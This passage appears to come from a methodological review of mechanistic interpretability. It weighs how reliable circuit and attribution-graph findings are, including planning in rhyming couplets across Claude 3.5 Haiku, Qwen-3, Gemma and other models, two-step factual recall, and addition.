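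Changing the method could have a larger effect. For a small Llama model that had to name a later year, one configuration found a circuit with 10 edges and another found one with 28. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The first disagreed with the full model on 20 per cent of prompts and the second on 19 per cent, so there is almost no reason to prefer either on performance. On the task with names, all the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their differences are less interesting.

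An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so this kind of noise doesn't affect the graph. The noise becomes a problem when an analyst generalises from one prompt, for example by claiming the model answers all questions about state capitals the same way.

More prompts would reduce noise, but they can't single out one explanation if several fit all possible data equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for it in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

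Each sub-network also had many interpretations. XOR can mean "a or b, but not both", or it can mean "a without b, or b without a", which gives the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted every way of assigning logic gates to the neurons that was consistent with their activations. On average, a sub-network had 536, which makes about 45,500 explanations for one tiny network. Every network had more than one explanation, and the median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

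It isn't clear how far this extends to language models. The criteria were also lenient, because a sub-network only had to give the right outputs when run alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, could rule out some of the alternatives. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but predict the same results.

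That defence works for circuit accounts only if the rival accounts predict the same results for every intervention that matters to the reader. The two accounts of the acronym prompt don't, because they predict different results for blocking the first-letter features.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits can also differ without implying different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C" again, the model should predict "D". They kept the task fixed but varied how common the words were.

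The circuits looked specialised, since those for common and rare words shared fewer edges with each other than repeated extractions for words of similar frequency did. The gap was small, though, and in the largest model even repeated extractions had a Jaccard index of only 0.39.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixture). They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much performance improved. The improvement in the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as in that one, whereas specialised edges would have helped mainly in the condition where they were found. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

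A good control supports this result. The researchers trained small models to follow two rules that did use different components, and the same tests detected the difference. They conclude that discovery algorithms pick one of many interchangeable circuits, so low overlap alone is not evidence of different mechanisms.

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the circuits in the multiverse were interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where zero means chance agreement). Mahale concludes that the circuits do not share one mechanism.

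The two studies can be reconciled because they selected circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tuned one method to find circuits that performed well, while Mahale combined many methods and kept circuits that were often wrong. Even when Mahale's circuits were right 95 per cent of the time, kappa depended on the few examples they got wrong, so it gives little evidence about how they handle the rest. The obvious next test is to check whether the edges shared by most of the accurate circuits in the multiverse are enough to do the task.

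Neither study settles the matter for attribution graphs. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. Even if several graphs do reflect one mechanism, an analyst still has to write an explanation that is true of all of them. The claim that the model copies the token that followed the earlier match would still hold if the edges changed, but the claim that a particular connection carries the token would not.

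### A random network as a control

A flip rate could also be low because the method produces the same appealing explanation for any network. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent check for AI, in which researchers apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and measure how often it produces an equally good result.

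If B random networks give scores, and *k* of them match or beat the score of the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. A single match raises p to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues compared probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, with probes on random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did, but only in the middle layers.

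No one seems to have tested a full circuit-tracing pipeline on random networks as a control. Researchers would have to train a new transcoder on each random network, trace a graph, and give it to an annotator who doesn't know which network it came from. A random network won't output the correct answer, such as "Austin", so they would have to trace whatever token it ranks highest. If annotators still found plausible mechanisms, a readable graph would be poor evidence that the analyst has found a real mechanism.

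The random-network control tests whether the method finds structure where training put none, whereas intervening on random features in the trained model tests whether the analyst chose the right features. It's a low bar, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues say, because beating a random network doesn't show that a particular explanation is right.

### What a multiverse of attribution graphs should vary

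Parekh has come closest to a multiverse analysis of attribution graphs, but varied only the pruning thresholds. Across nine combinations of thresholds, pairs of pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The edges that survived all nine carried about 81 per cent of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89 per cent in Llama. So the versions differed mostly in their weak edges, at least on the short factual prompts in the study.

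A full multiverse should also vary the other choices an analyst makes.

| Choice | Options to compare |
|---|---|
| Replacement model | A CLT and a PLT, each with two seeds, and neurons |
| Prompt | Several wordings of the same question |
| Output to trace | The top token's logit, or its lead over a rival |
| Ranking of nodes | With and without negative weights, or by a different measure of importance |
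| Pruning | Several thresholds, both for nodes and for edges |
| Labels | Two people working separately, and a program |
| Supernodes | Several grouping rules |
| Intervention | Several steering factors and layer ranges, with attention frozen and free |

The MIT licence case suggests that the choice of replacement model could matter most. Patel and colleagues took a first step towards comparing such choices by running their annotation program on both neuron and transcoder graphs of questions about capitals. Their program ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the flow of influence between features, so the multiverse should include at least one grouping rule that uses the graph's structure.

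Some evidence suggests that graphs for differently worded prompts share a core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced graphs for concepts inside a model, rather than for its output, on 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found a similar core when it compared graphs across small changes to a prompt. The activation of core nodes changed by 41 per cent on average, compared with 122 per cent for random nodes and 202 per cent for the nodes that varied most between graphs. Some of that gap presumably exists by construction, since a node whose activation collapses is likely to drop out of the graph.

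The ranking rule matters mainly for small graphs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared several ways of ranking CLT features and found that their performance converged once a circuit contained 400 or more features. People rarely read circuits that large. One method ranks features by the effect of removing each one, but in Gemma-2-2B only about 185 features had any measurable effect, so the method had to order the rest at random.

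Covering the choices in the table can take a manageable amount of work. For example, five replacement models and four wordings require 20 graphs. Applying two ranking rules, three thresholds and three grouping rules to each graph gives 360 specifications without further tracing. Interventions would add more work, but researchers could run them on a random sample of the specifications.

The harder part is to decide in advance what counts as the same claim. For the Dallas prompt, a program could check how much of the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" passes through features that are also active for other Texan cities. It could then assign each graph to one of four claims. Here is a made-up result:

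| Claim | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The model uses both Texas and a direct link from Dallas | 260 |
| It uses only Texas | 60 |
| It uses only a direct link | 30 |
| The graph shows neither | 10 |

The flip rate is 44 per cent overall, but the first two claims agree that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. If the analyst claims only this, 320 specifications support it and the flip rate falls to 20 per cent. Only 60 specifications support the claim that Texas is the only route. Researchers should therefore calculate the flip rate for the claim they actually make, and register the rule for sorting the graphs so they can't pick the most favourable version later.

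A multiverse analysis covers only the choices that someone thought to include. In a many-analyst study, independent teams get the same data and question and make their own choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reviews several such studies from other fields, including one in which 73 teams produced widely varying estimates for a question about immigration policy. Because these studies can take years to coordinate, the paper uses AI analysts instead, and varies the underlying model and its instructions to see how each affects the conclusion.

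AI analysts would suit circuit tracing, since programs can already label and group features with little effort. They should be tested on unfamiliar prompts, because a language model trained on text about the Dallas example will probably be biased toward finding a Texas feature. They may also share tendencies that human analysts don't, so a few human teams should analyze the same graphs for comparison.

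Some errors would go undetected even if every specification led to the same conclusion. For example, if all of them freeze attention, the flip rate could be zero for an explanation that leaves out the most important step.

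## Repeating the test in other models and with other methods

A multiverse analysis varies the researchers' choices but keeps the same model. Researchers can also test a finished explanation in another model, or with a method that shares few of the original's choices. They have done this most often for the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. Five later studies bear on that claim, and they seem to contradict each other because they measured different things.

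### Haiku and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line by improvising, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, settling on "rabbit" first and then writing towards it. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise.

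The graph for "rabbit" suggested the opposite, because its important features were active on the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which fed into features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, so the planned word seemed to influence the words before it.

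When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they injected features for "green", they could get a line that ended in "green". Steering worked only at the line break. This counts against the idea that the injected features simply made the text more likely to mention green things, because injecting them at other tokens should then have worked too.

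In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word ("rabbit" or "green") 70 per cent of the time. The scoring may have been a little lenient, since one of the "rabbit" lines the researchers show as a success ends in "hare". A bigger limitation is that an injection shows only that Haiku can follow a plan placed at the line break, not that it usually makes one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. They say the transcoder may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan. Suppressing the "rabbit" features is better evidence of what Haiku normally does, because those features were already active.

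### Forward and backward planning in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which Ameisen co-wrote, divides the claim that a model plans into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

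The researchers began with a short-range case in the Qwen-3 family. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Only the largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, did so reliably, and the smallest ones always wrote "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the model wrote the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected the models' mistakes, while boosting random features didn't help.

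A rival explanation was that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features. Most of the effect disappeared, so the direct route is not enough to explain the result.

They then tested couplets, using 985 first lines written by Qwen-3 32B. At the end of each first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and added the features for a different sound at 7 times their original strength. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line took the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The paper compares this with the 60 per cent of couplets that the largest model rhymes without steering. That comparison makes the steering look more effective than it was, because the researchers steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly.

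To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original words. It didn't, even though steering had changed the earlier words, and in the two larger models had changed them more than random sampling would.

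This negative result has some weak points. The researchers found the factors −3 and 7 by hand and report the couplet test only for that pair, so other factors might produce a different result. Their rule for finding rhyme features also misses many of them.

More importantly, the intervention changed features for a sound, whereas the Haiku story is about a specific word. Many words rhyme with "stayed", so a line needs little preparation to end in one of them, but much more to end in "rabbit".

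The researchers found some word features in Qwen-3, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They used features like this to steer models that were given the openings of unrelated children's stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

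Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model keeps information about its rhyme. They trained probes on the model's activations at a single token to predict the rhyme word it would go on to write. Probes at the line break were more accurate than probes at the first word of the new line in every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

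A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui copied activations from one run into another. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations at one token with those from a line ending in "fear". In one successful case, the model's second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

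Patching at the line break worked in only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, where patching the best layer produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval, 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though a probe could detect the rhyme there. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead.

The 63 per cent comes from the best of 62 layers, which would normally be suspicious. But Ma and Rui searched the other models' layers in the same way and found nothing similar. They also patched all the layers at once, which removes the choice of layer, and got 67 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 per cent in the others. A more serious problem is that they used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. A steering experiment with far more prompts gave the same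 pattern for the largest model in each family, so the contrast between those models is probably real.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also found that information was easier to read from a model's activations than to use to change its output. Probes could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when the researchers copied in the final activations from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

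Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so their results don't show whether the coming rhyme affects the earlier words of the line in any of the models. Patching "fright" would also strongly affect the rhyme in a model that computes it only at the end of the line, by attending back to that word.

### Twenty-three models and a simpler method

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the most favourable conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and used no transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines. They then multiplied the difference between two families' averages by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at one token.

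Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so the two studies agree wherever they overlap.

Maar and colleagues also report backward planning in all 23 models. Their test removes the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asks the model to fill in the missing word. For example, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", and the test is whether it still produces a word that rhymes with "brick". Every model produced words from the right rhyme family more often than chance.

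A model that improvises could produce the same result. Suppose it has written "She saw a cat in the" without any plan and now needs a rhyme for "light". It will probably choose "night", because "night" fits the line. If someone removes the first line, "night" is still a likely completion. The rhyme can be predicted from the line in either case, so the test can't show whether the model chose the rhyme to fit the line or wrote the line to suit the rhyme.

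The Qwen-3 test avoids this problem by comparing two lines under the same steering. This difference may explain why the two studies appear to disagree about Qwen-3 couplets, although they also changed different things inside the models. Maar and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the Qwen-3 work, and both studies find that planning gets stronger with model size.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from question answering. At the end of a question, they steered models from one answer towards another, for example from "eye" to "heart". All 23 models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, before writing any noun. It is hard to see why an improvising model would do this. The result also fits the "accountant" result in Qwen-3.

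Their closest match to the Haiku experiment was a small test with two rhyming words, "night" and "light". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, such as Haiku. That would reconcile most of the results, but nobody has tested it on a range of larger open models.

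The results are more consistent on how rhyme information moves through the models. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in Gemma-2-9B by patching only two attention heads, both of which attend to the end of the first line. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect at Gemma-3-27B's line break to five heads. The Qwen-3 models also attend to the end of the first line when the second is nearly finished. A standard attribution graph couldn't have explained why these heads attend where they do, because it holds attention patterns fixed.

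### The same poem in Gemma, and then code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To make their definition of planning falsifiable, they required a feature to meet two conditions. It must promote a word that comes later in the output, and suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later word, and remove the later word.

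No features met both requirements on this poem. The ones that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, so the researchers concluded that Gemma improvised. This is a reasonable reading of one poem, but their sparse autoencoders may have missed a feature. The definition also excludes plans for a sound, so the test would have classified Gemma as improvising even if it had selected the rhyme early and the word late.

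The researchers then applied the same definition to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised, and 36 as neither. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model had written the part of the code that needed it. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the "1".

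The definition requires only that the tokens in between change. If suppressing a feature makes the model end the function early for any reason, the "1" disappears with the rest of the function. Nainani and colleagues excluded nonsensical outputs, but a sensible program that works differently would still count as evidence of a plan. Running the same procedure on matched random features would show how often this happens.

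### What a failed retest can refute

| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | Did the ending follow? | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | 70% in 25 poems | Yes, in the published examples |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Features for a rhyme sound | About 40% in the two largest | They changed, but fitted no better |
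| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | All activations at the line break | 63% in Gemma-3-27B, hardly ever elsewhere | Not measured |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | An average difference at one token | Yes, in all of them | Yes, by a test that improvisation could pass |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Groups of autoencoder features | No plan found in one poem | No |

None of the failures in this table refutes the claim by Lindsey and colleagues that one model, Haiku, plans on some poems. If Gemma improvises the same couplet, that doesn't show that Haiku does too. The failures do count against a broader claim that language models in general choose a rhyme word first and write towards it. How much they narrow that claim depends on which test of backward planning one accepts.

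Evidence against the original explanation would have to come from tests on Haiku itself. For example, suppressing the planned words on new poems might leave the lines unchanged, or intervening on random features at the line break might change the rhyme as often as intervening on the planned words does.

The retests changed the method as well as the model. The Haiku study used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the Qwen-3 study used per-layer transcoders, and Nainani and colleagues used autoencoders. A useful experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would be to train a CLT on each of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Patching suggests that only Gemma uses the line break, so if the CLT graphs showed a plan there in both models, the Qwen graph would be misleading. That would make the Haiku graph less convincing too, but it would not weaken the evidence from that study's interventions.

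Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't independently reproduce the Haiku result, because they would need the model's weights and its transcoder, and Anthropic has published neither. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, collaborated on replications and extensions of attribution-graph research, but experiments on a closed model still depend on its owner.

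Anthropic has since repeated the poem test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit.

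The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and steered with the difference between the two. With enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The experiment used no transcoder, graph or supernodes, so it avoids most of the choices behind the original result, but it tested only one poem. The couplet was well known by 2026 and may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. If so, "rabbit" could appear at the line break because the model had memorized the line. The edit also added cheese to the description, which might lead to a mouse without any change of plan. A new couplet would address the memorization problem, and changing only the rhyme words would avoid adding cheese.

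Outsiders without access to the weights could still make such a test more convincing. They could write new couplets and register the steering factor and scoring rule beforehand, and Anthropic could then run the experiment and publish every result.

### Two-step recall in other models

The Dallas finding has held up better in other models. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin partly through Texas and partly by a direct route. Hanna and colleagues traced a similar two-step circuit in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Arora and colleagues repeated a case study from the Haiku paper using plain neurons instead of transcoder features and got similar results.

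The strongest evidence comes from Birardi and Paulo's thousands of swaps between states in Gemma-2-2B, which did much better than random features. We would have no reason to expect a graph drawn to fit the answer to pass that test.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the intermediate state is an artefact of one transcoder or one analyst's labels. The intermediate step is well supported for US state capitals, but the results provide much less evidence about other kinds of two-step recall, which need their own tests. Birardi and Paulo's results for those were mixed, and in Haiku, replacing Texas with somewhere that wasn't a US state took a stronger injection.

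### Addition

According to the addition story, Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of a sum separately. Lindsey and colleagues retested part of this story in texts that don't look like arithmetic. The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in astronomical tables and in lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960, so the volume appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36).

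When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a better test than reversing a digit in 36 + 59, because the proposed explanation predicts exactly which final digit should appear (8, since 9 + 9 = 18), and few other explanations would predict 1998.

Work on other models supports the same division of labour. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined individual neurons in several open models and found that many of the important ones responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how open models represent whole numbers and found a helix, which combines a straight line for a number's size with circles that repeat at fixed intervals, including every ten numbers.

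Neither study used transcoders, and both appeared before the Haiku graphs, so Anthropic's interpretation of those graphs can't have influenced their findings, though the studies could have influenced that interpretation. Both studies separate size from the repeating pattern of digits.

They disagree about the next step. The Haiku graph shows a lookup table, with separate features for particular pairs of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by rotating around the circles, so one procedure covers every pair. Different models may use different methods, or a sparse transcoder may break a smooth rotation into separate entries that look like a table. Replacing one feature with another doesn't settle this, because 9 + 9 should end in 8 either way.

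### Other claims that changed

Several smaller claims from attribution graphs have also met with contrary evidence, often from the people who made them.

| Claim | What the evidence showed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku improvises the end of the carrot couplet | "Rabbit" features were active at the line break, and suppressing them changed the line | Refuted for this couplet, by researchers who had expected it |
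| Models keep the planned rhyme at the line break | Among open models, steering there works well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Narrowed |
| A feature in the addition graph detects sums ending in 5 | It was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 | Refuted by its own authors |
| Haiku finds opposites with one circuit for all languages | Much of the circuit is shared, but English has a special role | Narrowed by its own authors |
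| A supernode in Gemma represents the company behind Windows | Swapping in its counterpart for Oculus produced the name of a headset | Label refuted, replacement label untested |
| Gemma recites the MIT licence from memory | A different transcoder suggests that it uses general grammar | Unresolved |

The claim about languages became narrower but did not fail. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. This risky prediction succeeded, although the new features needed about four times their usual activation before the answer changed.

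Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The shared features also had stronger links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. One crucial step, from "opposite" to "large", seems to work by changing attention, so the graph doesn't show it. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The amount of sharing therefore depends on the model, so a result from Haiku can't be assumed to hold for others.

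A replication can both support an earlier account and complicate it. The interpretability company Goodfire used a CLT to retrace GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year. The CLT revealed interesting structure with little human guidance, which Goodfire counts as validation. But the results also hinted that sparse models may break a computation into different steps from those that earlier methods found. It is still unclear which set of steps GPT-2 itself uses. More graphs from the same CLT are unlikely to settle the question, but an intervention for which the two accounts predict different years might settle it.
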